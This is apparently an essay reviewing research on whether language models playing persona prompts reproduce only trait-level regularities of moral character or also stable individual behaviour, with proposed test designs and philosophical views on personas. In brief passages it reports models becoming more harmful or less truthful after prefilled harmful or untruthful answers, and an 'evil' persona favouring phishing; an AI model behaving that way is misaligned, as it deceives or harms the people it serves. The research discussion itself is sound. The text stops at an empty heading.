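# Do language models encode the statistical regularities of moral character without the generative structure of individuality?

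## What the question asks

In 2026 a team led by Nuermaimaiti Wubuli had two language models, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek, answer moral dilemmas as characters with dark traits, such as narcissism, or light ones, such as faith in humanity. The models' answers shifted in the same direction as those of real people with such traits. But the dark characters were nearly identical to one another, and so were the light ones, according to Beautiful Minds' *What AI Gets Wrong When It Plays a Personality*.

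Someone who has read a lot about narcissists can say what narcissists tend to do. It is a different task to play one particular narcissist through a week of ordinary decisions, so that Thursday's conduct fits Monday's. The question is whether language models can do this second task or only reproduce the general tendencies.

### Models and persona prompts

A language model is a computer program, built as a very large neural network, that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that might come next. To write, it draws one piece according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers usually train a model in two stages. In base training, they run the network over a huge amount of text and adjust its internal numbers to give more probability to the words that actually followed, minimising the sum of $-\log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots,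 w_{t-1})$ over the words $w_t$ of the text. The resulting base model will continue almost any text, such as a sermon, a court transcript or a threatening letter. In post-training, they train it further on example conversations and ratings of its answers, until it behaves as an assistant that answers questions and declines some requests.

*The Morality of Probability* (2025) distinguishes models such as GPT-4.1, which answer in a single pass, from "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o-series, which work through hidden intermediate steps first. GPT-4.1 is one of the two models in Wubuli's study, so results from it may not carry over to reasoning models.

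A persona prompt tells a model which character to answer as. *Personality-based alignment of large language models and its impact on moral judgment* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical one. The prompt is in Chinese and tells the model only that it is a character with traits such as honesty, fairness, sincerity, modesty and freedom from greed. It doesn't give the character a job, a family or a past, or describe the circumstances in which the character might be dishonest, so anything else about the character must come from the model.

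### Traits and the inventories that measure them

A trait is a lasting tendency that varies from person to person. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* defines a trait as a pattern of thinking, feeling and behaving that stays consistent over time and across relevant situations. Psychologists mostly measure traits with questionnaires called inventories.

The best-known set of personality traits is the Big Five. Extraverted people are sociable, assertive and talkative, and agreeable people are trusting, warm and modest. Conscientiousness covers order, duty and self-discipline, neuroticism covers anxiety, hostility and low mood, and openness covers imagination and a taste for art and variety. *Variation in social media sensitivity across people and contexts* measured these traits with the BFI-2, a common inventory of 60 items, each answered on a five-point scale. Studies like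 this one measure a person's agreeableness by averaging twelve of the answers.

HEXACO, a rival set of six traits, is roughly the Big Five plus Honesty-Humility. *Memory‐Based Deception Detection* says this trait was added because researchers thought it important that people differ in their tendency to cheat.

Two other sets of traits deal directly with moral character. The Dark Tetrad is Machiavellianism (cold, strategic manipulation), narcissism (grandiosity and entitlement), psychopathy (callousness and impulsiveness) and sadism (pleasure in other people's pain). The Light Triad is humanism (valuing the worth of each individual), Kantianism (treating people as ends, not merely as tools) and faith in humanity (believing people are basically good). Scott Barry Kaufman, who wrote the Beautiful Minds essay, developed the Light Triad inventory with colleagues in 2019.

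The dark traits overlap but are distinct. One study in the review *The Dark Tetrad and academic dishonesty* found that people high in Machiavellianism or psychopathy put more effort into their lies, while people high in narcissism were more likely to think their lies were believable. These effects are small (standardised coefficients between .10 and .18), and a simulation in which every dark character acts alike would lose them.

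### Why a trait score is not a person

Take two invented people, Vera and Tom, and suppose that somebody counts their lies over forty occasions, ten of each of four kinds.

| Occasion | Vera's lies | Tom's lies |
|---|---|---|
| Covering up a mistake at work | 8 | 1 |
| Claiming expenses | 6 | 0 |
| Sparing a friend's feelings | 1 | 7 |
| Impressing a stranger | 1 | 8 |
| All forty occasions | 16 | 16 |

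An accurate measure of overall dishonesty would give Vera and Tom the same score, even though anyone who had worked with both could tell them apart. Suppose a language model plays "a somewhat dishonest person" and lies on four occasions in ten, whatever the occasion. Its total would match theirs, but it would not behave like either of them. A friend who knew the rows of the table could make a fair guess at what Vera would do if a cashier handed her too much change, but knowing only her total of 16 would not help.

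Psychologists argued for more than two decades over whether real people are like Vera and Tom, in what they call the person–situation debate. Walter Mischel started it in 1968 with his book *Personality and Assessment*, in which he argued that behaviour varies too much between situations for broad traits to characterise anyone. His main evidence was that the correlation between a trait score and a behaviour, or between behaviour in one situation and behaviour in another, seldom went above .30 or .40 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one).

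Some of the studies that Mischel reviewed concerned moral character, including Hartshorne and May's 1928 studies of deceit (Fleeson, 2004, *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate*). Newer work on cheating also gives evidence against traits. Keller and Kiss (2024), in *Who Cheats?*, gave adolescents the chance to cheat in two rounds of data collection and found that surprisingly few did so in both. In the experiment in *Memory‐Based Deception Detection*, 75% of participants cheated, and the cheaters did not differ significantly from the fair players in Honesty-Humility. That last result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a situation that leads three-quarters of people to cheat leaves little room for a trait to make a difference.

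Defenders of traits replied that a correlation of .40 is not small. In the W. W. Norton textbook chapter *The Person-Situation Debate*, David Funder converts it into a rate of correct guesses. If chance gives 50%, a correlation of .40 gives 70% (50% plus half the correlation). He and Daniel Ozer also converted the results of some classic experiments on how situations affect behavior, including Stanley Milgram's work on obedience, into correlations and got values between .36 and .42. If traits are weak predictors, then by that standard so are situations. This seems right, and it refutes the idea that traits do nothing, though it doesn't show that a trait score tells you what somebody will do next.

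Funder and Fleeson draw opposite lessons from nearly the same example. Funder writes that the most talkative person at a party will probably also be the most talkative in the queue at a government office. Fleeson writes that the most talkative people at a party are unlikely to be the most talkative in a seminar. The arithmetic supports Fleeson. At a correlation of .35, the best guess for someone two standard deviations above average at the party is 0.7 standard deviations above average in the seminar, which is more talkative than most people but probably not the most talkative.

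### Traits as distributions

Fleeson tried to resolve the debate by treating a trait as a person's distribution of behaviour rather than a fixed level. Several times a day for a few weeks, he had people rate how extraverted or conscientious they were being at that moment, on a scale from 1 to 7. The typical person varied more from one occasion to the next than people's averages varied from each other. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* cites similar findings that differences between people account for only 18% to 33% of the variation in momentary behaviour on the Big Five, which leaves at least two-thirds of it within each person.

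But a person's average for one week correlates at about .9 with their average for another week, which Fleeson counts among the highest correlations in psychology.

Both findings can hold because averaging cancels out the variation between occasions. If behaviour on two single occasions correlates at $r$, the averages of two sets of $k$ occasions correlate at $kr / (1 + (k-1)r)$, by the Spearman–Brown formula. With $r = .3$ and $k = 20$, the averages correlate at .90. Several reports a day for a week provide twenty occasions. So, as Fleeson concludes, Mischel was right about single acts and the trait psychologists were right about long-run averages.

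On this view, a simulation of a person must match both that person's average behaviour and how much it varies. Real introverts are sometimes outgoing, so a simulated introvert who acts introverted every time is inaccurate, even if the label and the direction of the trait are correct.

A distribution still doesn't show when the loud evenings happen. Vera's and Tom's distributions have the same centre and nearly the same spread. Fleeson and Jayawickreme (2014) accept this limit in *Whole Trait Theory*. They treat the distribution as the descriptive side of a trait and argue that a trait also needs an explanatory side, with mechanisms that explain how people react differently to different situations.

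### Situation profiles

Mischel, whose view had changed considerably since 1968, later provided evidence that the timing is itself part of a person. *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (Mischel and Shoda, 1995) drew on a study of children aged 7 to 13 at a six-week residential summer camp. Observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours and recorded behaviors such as verbal aggression, compliance, whining and friendly talk in five situations: another child teased or threatened the child, another child approached in a friendly way, an adult praised the child, an adult warned the child, or an adult gave the child a time-out.

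The analysis is worth going through, because it shows what individuality looks like as a measurement. Write the behaviour of person $p$ in situation $s$ as

$$b_{ps} = m_s + t_p + i_{ps} + e$$

where $m_s$ is how people in general act in that situation, $t_p$ is how far this person stands above or below others overall (the part a trait score captures), $i_{ps}$ is this person's particular departure in this particular situation, and $e$ is noise. The researchers rescaled every child's behaviour against the camp's norm for each situation, which takes out $m_s$. They then split the observations into two separate samples and correlated each child's pattern across the five situations in one sample with the same child's pattern in the other. A child who is simply more aggressive all round, by $t_p$, gains nothing from that comparison, since a constant shift does not affect a correlation. If traits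 and noise were the whole story, the average correlation should have been zero.

Mischel and Shoda describe a person's pattern of behavior across situations in if–then form (if an adult warns him, then he lashes out), called a situation profile. One child was over two standard deviations more verbally aggressive than the others when an adult gave a warning, but less aggressive than average when another child made a friendly approach. Another child was most aggressive when approached in a friendly way and about average when warned. The stability of these profiles was .47 for verbal aggression, .41 for compliance, .28 for whining and .19 for friendly, helpful talk.

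These correlations are moderate, and the one for the kindest of the four behaviours is low. The evidence for stable profiles is therefore stronger for aggression than for decency, at least among children at that camp. But profile stability does seem to be related to how people see themselves. In a study of 63 college students, those who saw themselves as consistently conscientious were no more consistent across situations than the rest, but their situation profiles were stable, at about .5. The profiles of students who saw themselves as inconsistent were hardly stable at all.

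Mischel and Shoda attribute a profile to a network of mental units: the categories through which a person reads a situation, expectations, feelings, goals, and plans for acting on them. People differ in which units come to mind easily and in how one sets off another. For example, a child who reads a friendly approach as mockery will snap at it. The same network determines both the child's overall level of aggression and where it appears, and it keeps working in situations the child has never met. In humans, "generative structure" means whatever makes a person's conduct in new situations fit their conduct in old ones, and this network is a fair example. A language model might have something that produces the same fit in a quite different way, so a network of mental units shouldn't be a requirement.

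However, variation alone is easy to produce. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, put short emotional passages with no moral bearing, such as a description of a foul smell, before moral choices. In clear-cut cases, the unpleasant passages reduced one small model's probability of taking the rule-following action by more than 30% on average. GPT-4.1 was steadier and showed no reliable shift when it judged other people's conduct. Such shifts show that a model's choices vary by situation, but they form a situation profile only if they recur in a pattern specific to one character.

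### Two claims in one sentence

A reader who replied to the Beautiful Minds essay suggested that current models capture the broad statistical regularities of moral character but lack the deeper structures that generate individuality. Each of these two claims could be true or false regardless of the other.

The regularities claim is that models encode associations between traits and behaviour, for instance that people high in Machiavellianism give less weight to moral norms. Researchers can test this against data from many people, and a model can pass just by describing the associations. The individuality claim is that a model playing a person has nothing beyond the trait label to make its choices consistent with being one person's. Testing this requires characters like Vera and Tom, who have the same score but differ in ways that must persist in new situations.

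A printed table of correlations contains the regularities but has no individuality. Conversely, a novelist with eccentric ideas about human nature can write a character who stays recognisable throughout a long novel but doesn't fit the patterns found in surveys.

Wubuli's finding counts partly against the claim that language models encode the regularities of moral character, though the study is easily taken to support it. Differences between types are themselves regularities, and the model fails to keep two types apart when a Machiavellian and a sadist come out the same. The individuality claim concerns a separate question, whether two Machiavellians would differ from each other, each in a stable way.

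A model that appears to lack the generative structure of individuality might not have it, or might have it but need more than a one-sentence prompt to show it. Base training is a reason to take the second possibility seriously. Most training text has a particular author, and a model would predict the next line of Vera's emails better from her habits in the earlier lines than from her type alone. Post-training is a reason for doubt, since it pushes a model towards the manner of a single assistant. So the individuality claim could be true of a model given only a list of five virtues but false of the same model after it reads a hundred pages of somebody's letters.

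## How a test can tell description from enactment

The equation for the children at the summer camp had one term, $t_p$, for how far a person stands above or below other people overall. A trait score captures only part of that. Two people can get the same score on an honesty inventory although one of them lies more than the other in every kind of situation, so the equation needs two terms where it had one. Write the behaviour of person $p$ in situation $s$ on occasion $k$ as

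$$b_{psk} = m_s + \beta T_p + a_p + i_{ps} + e_{psk}$$

- $m_s$ is the situation average. Most people lie more readily about a friend's haircut than to a customs officer.
- $\beta T_p$ is the trait effect. $T_p$ is the person's trait score, in standard deviations from the mean, and $\beta$ is how much behaviour changes, on average, for each standard deviation.
- $a_p$ is the stable personal offset, meaning how far this person stands above or below what their score predicts, whatever the situation.
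- $i_{ps}$ is the stable person-by-situation deviation. A person's values of $i_{ps}$ across situations make up their situation profile.
- $e_{psk}$ is noise, which covers everything that doesn't recur, such as a bad night's sleep.

The trait effect is the regularity, and the offset and the profile together are the individuality. Vera and Tom, who told sixteen lies each but on different kinds of occasion, differ only in $i_{ps}$. (Researchers have fitted a similar sum to the stable differences between language models themselves.)

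The effect of a trait can depend on the situation. Narcissism, for example, might matter more in front of an audience. This is still a regularity, because it holds for narcissists in general. A model that has learned it will produce characters whose conduct changes sensibly from one situation to the next, but characters with the same score on the trait will all change in the same way.

### An invented population and four programs

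Suppose that a trait correlates at .25 with some dishonest behaviour, measured on a scale with a standard deviation of 10 points. The trait then explains 6.25% (.25 squared) of the variance between people in any one situation. Let the personal offset account for another 18.75%, the situation profile for 25% and noise for the remaining 50%. These shares are made up, but the trait and the offset together account for 25%, which is within the range researchers have found for the Big Five.

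Someone who knows only how people in general act in a situation will typically misjudge a given person by 10 points. Knowing the person's trait score reduces the error to 9.7 ($\sqrt{93.75}$), and also knowing their offset and profile reduces it to 7.1 ($\sqrt{50}$). In this population, individuality (the offset and profile) explains seven times as much variance as the trait, but a simulator could omit it and still get the trait right.

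Four simple computer programs could simulate these people. Each receives a character's name, a trait score and a situation, and returns a behaviour.

- The trait-only program returns the average for people with that score, $m_s + \beta T_p$.
- The noise program adds a fresh random number to that average every time.
- The lookup program draws a random offset and a random profile for each character once, stores them, and adds some noise. In a situation missing from its list, it keeps the character's offset but draws a new deviation.
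- The transfer program works like the lookup program, except that it bases a character's deviation in a new situation partly on the deviations in related ones.

Suppose also that real people's deviations in related situations, such as claiming expenses and filling in a timesheet, correlate at .5, and that the transfer program reproduces this. The last two columns of the table give correlations across characters after subtracting what the trait score predicts.

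| | Trait–behaviour correlation | Standard deviation | Same situation again | Related new situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | .25 | 10 | .47 | .33 |
| Trait-only program | 1.00 | 2.5 | nothing left to correlate | nothing left to correlate |
| Noise program | .25 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Lookup program | .25 | 10 | .47 | .20 |
| Transfer program | .25 | 10 | .47 | .33 |

Only the transfer program matches the people in every column. The differences between the rows suggest what a test of a language model should measure.

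### Direction

All four programs get the direction right, because characters with higher scores behave more dishonestly. A much cruder program, containing only the information that dark traits are bad and light traits are good, would too. It would predict more lying, cheating and cruelty for every dark trait, and it would nearly always get the direction right without any information about how narcissism differs from sadism. So getting the direction right shows that a model correctly associates the trait with good or bad, but the model could still be like any of the four programs.

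### Size and spread

The trait-only program fails on size and spread, but a researcher could easily miss this. One standard deviation of the trait changes its output by 2.5 points, exactly as in the invented people, so a study that compared the average high scorer with the average low scorer would find that the program matches them perfectly. The failure shows only in the correlation, which is 1.00 instead of .25, and in the spread, which is a quarter of what it should be. This is one form of flattening, in which simulated people of one type vary less than real people do.

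The choice of characters also affects the result. Researchers often find it convenient to prompt for extremes, such as a ruthless manipulator and a saint. If half the characters stand two standard deviations above the mean and half stand two below, a perfectly accurate simulator will produce a correlation of about .46 when the population value is .25, because the sample has no one near the middle. A correlation that looks too strong might therefore come from the model exaggerating or from the researcher's choice of prompts. Giving the simulated characters the same range of scores as the human sample removes this ambiguity.

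The noise program passes on both size and spread. Its population looks right in every histogram, and it contains no people at all.

### Discriminant validity

Testing discriminant validity takes at least two traits. Suppose real Machiavellians lie in 40% of situations where a lie would profit them and hurt somebody for no gain in 5%, while the figures for real sadists are 25% and 30%. A simulation that returns 33% and 18% for both may get the direction of every effect right and come close on average size, but it fails to distinguish the two traits. Wubuli's dark characters looked much like this. Any of the four programs would pass if it started from the correct averages for each trait, and fail if it used one average for all the dark traits.

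The dark traits overlap in real people, so simulated Machiavellians and sadists should resemble each other about as much as real ones do. A prompt that names one trait leaves the others unspecified, while a human respondent has a score on all of them, so a fairer comparison would give each simulated character a full set of scores copied from a real respondent.

*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a manipulation that could sharpen this test. Ward's team count a model as intending an outcome if it changes its answer once the outcome is certain to happen anyway. For instance, if a user reports a heart attack, a model may advise calling an ambulance. If the user adds that an ambulance is on its way, a model that intended to get one there should move on to something else, such as aspirin. In one of the paper's scenarios, a user wants a better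 job, the only suitable one is their boss's, and spreading rumours about the boss would help. Ward's team tested models acting as assistants, but such scenarios would suit characters as well. A Machiavellian should lose interest in the rumours when another good job turns up, while a sadist might carry on. Both would spread rumours in the original scenario, so the test needs the version with another job to tell them apart.

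### Coherence

To test coherence, a researcher needs several characters with identical trait scores and different particulars. Each character goes through the same situations twice, in separate conversations. The researcher subtracts the behavior predicted by the situation and the trait, then correlates the remainders from the two runs. Without the subtraction, the trait-only program would score as the most coherent, because it repeats the same stereotype every time.

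A coherent character can give different answers to different people. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a dishonest car dealer with two customers, one who knows only the car's mileage and one who knows only its age. A dealer who stays in character will lie to the first about the age and to the second about the mileage.

Repetition is the easiest condition, and the lookup program passes it. Rewording is harder, because a program that stores its deviations under the exact words of a question treats a paraphrase as a new question and loses the profile, unless it stores them by kind of situation instead. Only related new situations separate the lookup program from the transfer program, and the difference is between correlations of .20 and .33. Testing for individuality needs a larger sample than testing for regularities. Detecting this difference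 reliably takes about 380 characters if each supplies one pair of answers, compared with about 120 to detect the original trait–behaviour correlation of .25.

If a character description says that Vera hides her mistakes at work, a model that makes her do so has followed an instruction. The test should therefore count only situations that the description leaves open. Models also train on so much text that a researcher can rarely be sure a moral dilemma is new to the model, which might be using something like a very long lookup list.

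Separate conversations matter because, within one conversation, a model can stay consistent by continuing the pattern of its earlier answers. Ward and colleagues started conversations with ready-made answers, varying the proportion that were harmful, and then measured what the model did next. Davinci, an older OpenAI model, became more harmful when more of the ready-made answers were harmful, but GPT-4 didn't. GPT-4 did become less truthful after a long run of untruthful answers, while the other models appeared steady. Ward and colleagues suspect that only GPT-4 was capable enough to pick up the pattern. They call a trait "stationary" if the earlier conversation doesn't affect it and "reflective" if it mirrors that conversation. Newer models may behave differently.

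A reflective trait isn't necessarily a fault in a simulated person, because people also use their past conduct as a guide. A model that reads forty of Vera's decisions and works out what she would do on the forty-first has done something impressive. But if it only repeats the proportion of lies in her record, it won't predict when she lies. This is a reason to run the test both with a fresh conversation for each situation and with a growing record of the character's choices.

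### Why a hundred answers are not a hundred people

Answers from a hundred runs of one persona prompt should not be treated as answers from a hundred participants, as an example from Shanahan and colleagues shows. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, then tries to guess it by asking up to twenty yes-or-no questions. A human player would choose an object and stick to it, whereas the model generates each answer to be consistent with its earlier ones. If the user gives up and asks what the object was, the model names one that fits. If the user regenerates that reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well.

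They say a character works the same way. The prompt "you are a narcissist" fits many narcissists. The model has a distribution over these possible characters that narrows as the conversation goes on, rather than picking one in advance. They compare the model to an improv performer who finds out who the character is along the way.

The prompt fixes $T_p$ and leaves $a_p$ and $i_{ps}$ open. A hundred fresh conversations with one question each will produce varied answers, but no character answers more than one question, so nobody can tell how much of the variation is individuality and how much is noise. In a human study, participant 17 is the same person from the first question to the last. The number of participants in the simulation is therefore the number of characters that persist from question to question. With one short prompt and no shared record, that number is zero, and running the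 prompt ten thousand times will only give a more exact estimate of how the model answers that prompt.

In their first experiment, Ward and colleagues asked models 100 yes-or-no questions about hostility to LGBTQ people and repeated the test 100 times. GPT-4's scores were less hostile and less spread out than those of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. They attribute the spread to randomness in the models' answers and changes in the order of the questions. Repeated sampling of this kind is like measuring one person's blood pressure a hundred times, which is useful for learning about the instrument but not about how blood pressure varies in a town.

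Shanahan and colleagues also mention a remedy. A model could write down its object in a hidden note at the start of the game and consult it later. The equivalent for characters is to have the model write a hundred different biographies, then put every question to each character with its biography in context. Reasoning models already write hidden notes, so they could commit to a character without help if the notes stay in context on later turns. But a hundred biographies by one model are a sample of what that model invents, and the test of spread would still have to check whether they vary as much as a hundred real narcissists do.

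### What passing would show

Researchers disagree about what it would show if a model passed every test, including one for coherence in new situations. They disagree partly because they have different ideas of what a character is.

Ward and colleagues define a model's character entirely by its behaviour. A character trait measure is a function $m$ that takes a set of prompts and responses and returns a score, such as the percentage of truthful answers. A trait is a particular score $s$. A model exhibits the trait consistently to the extent that the mean squared deviation, $\mathrm{E}[(m - s)^2]$, is small over a specified range of prompts. A character is a list of traits, and a model acts as a consistent character on that range of prompts if it exhibits every trait consistently.

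A researcher can check whether a model meets this definition, but averages can hide what matters. Ward and colleagues required small deviations so that a model answering at random wouldn't count as having a trait because of one lucky score. But a random answerer will get close to 50% every time if the test is long enough. With 100 yes-or-no questions, its score has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and with 2,500 questions only 1. It would then qualify as consistently half-truthful. The definition would also give Vera and Tom the same trait if $m$ counted all their lies together. The definition allows a separate measure for each kind of situation, which solves both problems, but then the result depends mostly on which measures the researcher chooses.

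Shanahan and colleagues describe a language model, together with the procedure that draws words from it, as a simulator, and the characters it produces as "simulacra" that exist only while it runs. A simulacrum can appear to have beliefs and goals, but the simulator has none of its own. On this view, passing the test would show that the model simulates individuals well, but would be no evidence that the model itself is honest or cruel. They were writing about base models, and said that the effect of further training was unclear and might start to break down the distinction between simulator and character. Anthropic's persona selection model extends the idea to present-day assistants. It holds that the language model simulates a character called the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the product behaves. A persona prompt may then produce a character played by the Assistant, which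 is itself simulated.

Other philosophers think a good enough simulation gives us reason to say the character exists. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, rely on Daniel Dennett's notion of a real pattern. Roughly, a pattern in some data is real if using it lets us describe the data more briefly than by listing every detail, and a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it lets us predict its behaviour efficiently and reliably. Keeling and Street argue that characters plausibly meet this standard, and that these characters arise in the exchange between user and model rather than inside the model. They leave open whether the characters are conscious.

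Keeling and Street's own comparison with a game of Dungeons and Dragons suggests how this could go wrong. Two friends, Roberta and Callum, play a ruthless queen and a rambling bard. Attributing wishes to the queen helps to predict the game, but there is no third mind at the table, because an explanation with only two players is simpler than one with two players and two characters. Keeling and Street think that conversations with models are different. The standard of prediction is useful even without any claim about minds. In the invented population, knowing a person's offset and profile as well as their trait score cut the typical error from 9.7 points to 7.1. If knowing a simulated character's earlier choices cuts the error in the same way, those choices contain information particular to that character.

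Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, argue that personas may be the right unit for counting minds in a language model. By a persona they mean a stable profile of dispositions that researchers can recognise across conversations and interpret as a character with fairly coherent values. In one version of their view, a mind is the stretch of a single conversation during which one persona is active, so a dramatic change of persona is a change of individual. In the other, a mind is the machinery inside the model that produces a given persona, so the same individual appears in thousands of conversations at once.

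Beckmann and Butlin draw part of their evidence from a small experiment on Qwen 3 32B, an open model. A long conversation had drawn the model into a persona that claimed to be conscious. As a model reads and writes, it stores internal numbers for each piece of text and reuses them later. Beckmann and Butlin left the text of the conversation unchanged but shifted the numbers stored for the model's own turns by about 15% towards its usual assistant manner. When asked "who are you?", the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times before the edit and a language model all ten times after it. So a persona's persistence depends at least partly on these stored numbers. The result is preliminary, since it comes from one model and one conversation. In ordinary use, the transcript still determines the persona, because a model computes nearly the same numbers whenever it rereads the same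 text.

An obvious objection is that a persona is a personality and not an individual. Phineas Gage, a railway worker, became impulsive and irreverent after an iron rod went through his head, and most people would say he was the same man with a changed character. Beckmann and Butlin call this view "coherent but not compulsory", but the objection seems right about individuality. Beckmann and Butlin find evidence for only a few personas: the helpful assistant, an "evil" persona and perhaps the one that claims to be conscious. These are closer to types than to Vera and Tom. Beckmann and Butlin also distinguish personas from roles, which are shallower. A model can play Charles Darwin without having a Darwin persona, and an assistant playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests. A character created by a one-sentence prompt is probably a role.

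Another finding they discuss is weaker evidence against individuality than it looks. Lu and colleagues had three models play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, and averaged each model's internal activity while it answered questions in each role. Four dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles in Gemma 2 27B, while Llama 3.3 70B needed nineteen. This suggests that a model's characters may differ in only a few ways. But the roles were types to begin with, and averaging over questions removes the person-by-situation deviations that distinguish one character from another of the same type.

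### What behaviour leaves undecided

Berger and Dung explain in a draft paper, *Mask or Mind?* (2026), why better behavioural tests won't settle the dispute on their own. An excellent role-player, by definition, behaves like the person it plays. The term "role-play" is also loose enough to explain nearly any result, since a model that lies can be described as playing a liar, and one that tells the truth as playing somebody honest. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, avoids part of the problem by speaking of "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". According to Berger and Dung, he also holds that a model which never dropped a character would realise it, meaning that it would have the character's quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires rather than merely play at having them. They reply that the internal processes might still differ even if all the behaviour were the same. Whether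 language models have a generative structure of individuality doesn't depend on who is right, because the definition requires only that something makes conduct in new situations fit conduct in old ones.

Behaviour gives limited evidence of where a profile comes from. The source might be the model's training, details in the prompt or the record of the conversation. Varying the prompt and clearing the record can partly separate these. It is harder to distinguish a character's preferences from the model's own. Berger and Dung suggest checking whether the model's behaviour responds more to incentives or to cues about the character, but they concede that a model might be playing a character who responds to incentives.

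Berger and Dung therefore recommend looking inside the model as well. In a study they cite, Gilg found a pattern of internal activity that appears to track how much a model likes a task. When the model played its assistant character, the pattern was strong for mathematics and weak for writing a phishing email. When the model played an "evil" character, it was strong for phishing. If all of a model's belief-like and desire-like states changed with the character in this way, Berger and Dung would count that as evidence that only the characters have beliefs and desires. A preference that stayed the same in every role would be evidence against that view.

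## What language models know about traits and morality

People who agree with "I make friends easily" tend to disagree with "I keep in the background". Anyone can guess this without survey data, because the two sentences nearly contradict each other. Similarly, a program that represents the meaning of sentences can use the wording of psychologists' questionnaires to recover much of what they have found about which traits go together.

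### From wording to correlations

Hommel and Arslan (2025), in *Language models accurately infer correlations between psychological items and scales*, built a program called SurveyBot3000 that reads two questionnaire items and predicts how strongly people's answers to them correlate. It can't hold a conversation or play a character. It started as a small language model that converts a sentence into a vector, a list of 768 numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity between two vectors $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

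$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine ranges from −1 to 1, as a correlation does. Hommel and Arslan trained the model until the cosine for two items approximated the correlation between people's answers to those items.

The original model hardly registered negation, so "I am the life of the party" was about as similar to "I keep in the background" (.35) as to "I make friends easily" (.32). It also gave weight to words unrelated to traits. "I often feel blue" was nearly as close to an item about often forgetting to put things away as to one about life lacking direction, apparently because of the word "often".

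To correct the first mistake, Hommel and Arslan trained the model on about 570,000 sentence pairs, labeled for contradiction, to give contradictory pairs negative cosines. To correct the second, they trained it on 74,339 correlations from real surveys. No item appeared in both the training and test data, so SurveyBot3000 predicts from wording alone, but it learned from human answers which parts of the wording matter.

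The researchers then tested the model with extra training on 246 items, from scales including HEXACO's Honesty-Humility and the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks people what they consider morally relevant. Peer reviewers had accepted the design before data collection. The model's predicted correlations for 30,135 pairs of items correlated at .59 with those in the answers of 387 Americans, after adjustment for sampling error. The figure was higher for pairs of whole scales, at .84, because averaging several items cancels out quirks of wording. The original model, without the extra training, reached .33 for items and .50 for scales.

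Hommel and Arslan's planned rules for excluding careless participants would have left only 136 of 470 people, so they had to loosen the rules. The accuracy for items was nearly the same under every set of rules they tried.

A correlation of .84 still allows large errors for particular pairs. When SurveyBot3000 predicted a positive correlation between two items, the real one was negative 19% of the time. Hommel and Arslan estimate that a positive prediction for two scales is about as accurate as a pilot study with 20 people. The program was weakest on attitudes, partly because attitude items correlate weakly with one another. *Comparing Human Expertise and Large Language Models Embeddings in Content Validity Assessment* (2025) used the program to sort the items of a Big Five questionnaire into their traits. The program placed all the neuroticism items correctly but only 30% of the conscientiousness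 items, and did worse overall than the model it was built from. Other methods sort items better. According to the review in *semanticfa* (2026), grouping items by meaning largely recovers the factors that established scales were designed to measure.

### General models against human judges

SurveyBot3000 had special training, so its success doesn't show that an ordinary chatbot encodes the same information. *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items* (Schoenegger, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025) tested two general models, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus (both since superseded), and PersonalityMap, a specialised program trained on personality data. The researchers chose 249 pairs of items from a large public inventory, with equal numbers of clearly negative, weak and clearly positive correlations. One pair was "I am an extraordinary person" and "I am easily discouraged".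 They also asked 254 laypeople and 272 academics in psychology and related fields to predict about 30 correlations each, using a slider from −1 to 1.

Every AI system beat the vast majority of individual people, including the academics. But when Schoenegger and colleagues took the median prediction for each pair, the academics as a group outperformed both general models on most measures, as did PersonalityMap. The median of a group is usually more accurate than its members because different people make different mistakes. The groups supplied at least 16 human predictions for each pair, while each general model was run three times. More runs would probably help the models less than more academics would help the group, because a model is likely to make the same mistake on an item in every run.

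Hommel and Arslan point out that general models were presumably trained on many existing items from public websites, which may also have given them an advantage that SurveyBot3000's designers tried to exclude. Some of the general models' accuracy could therefore come from memorisation. This matters for predicting how a newly invented trait will behave, but less for the claim that models encode the regularities, because a model that has memorised correlations still encodes them.

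Language models' knowledge of people extends beyond personality. *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?* (2025) concludes that models capture important parts of the structure connecting people's beliefs.

### Why language contains trait structure

The lexical hypothesis, a long-standing theory in personality research, would explain these results. According to this hypothesis, people develop words for the differences between individuals that matter to them, and more words for those that matter more. A language's vocabulary is therefore a rough record of the traits its speakers have noticed.

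*A social science trust taxonomy with emergent vectors and symmetry* recounts how researchers used this idea. An early study used a thesaurus to find more than 1,000 personality words, and Allport and Odbert later extended the list to 18,000. Other researchers asked many people to describe themselves in such terms and looked for answers that went together, which produced models with five or six factors. The Big Five and HEXACO thus came from ordinary language, so a system trained on ordinary language should do well on them.

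In *Deep Lexical Hypothesis*, Cutler and Condon estimated correlations between adjectives from how language models handle them, rather than from questionnaires. The resulting structure was much the same with 1,710 adjectives as with 18,000, and across language models. But neuroticism and openness, which are well established in human surveys, appeared only weakly and inconsistently. The use of adjectives in text therefore doesn't contain everything that surveys measure.

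*An atlas of personality, emotion and behaviour* argues that lexical research has concentrated on adjectives and largely ignored nouns and verbs, such as "hit" and "hug", which describe what people do to each other. Adjectives also name traits that many people share. English has "dishonest" and "two-faced", but it has no word for someone like Vera, who hides mistakes at work and never flatters a friend, since few speakers would use it. The lexical hypothesis therefore gives us good reason to expect models to know the regularities of character, but that reason doesn't extend to individuals like Vera. If models do know people like her, they must have learned it from longer texts, such as letters and novels.

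### Looking for moral concepts inside a model

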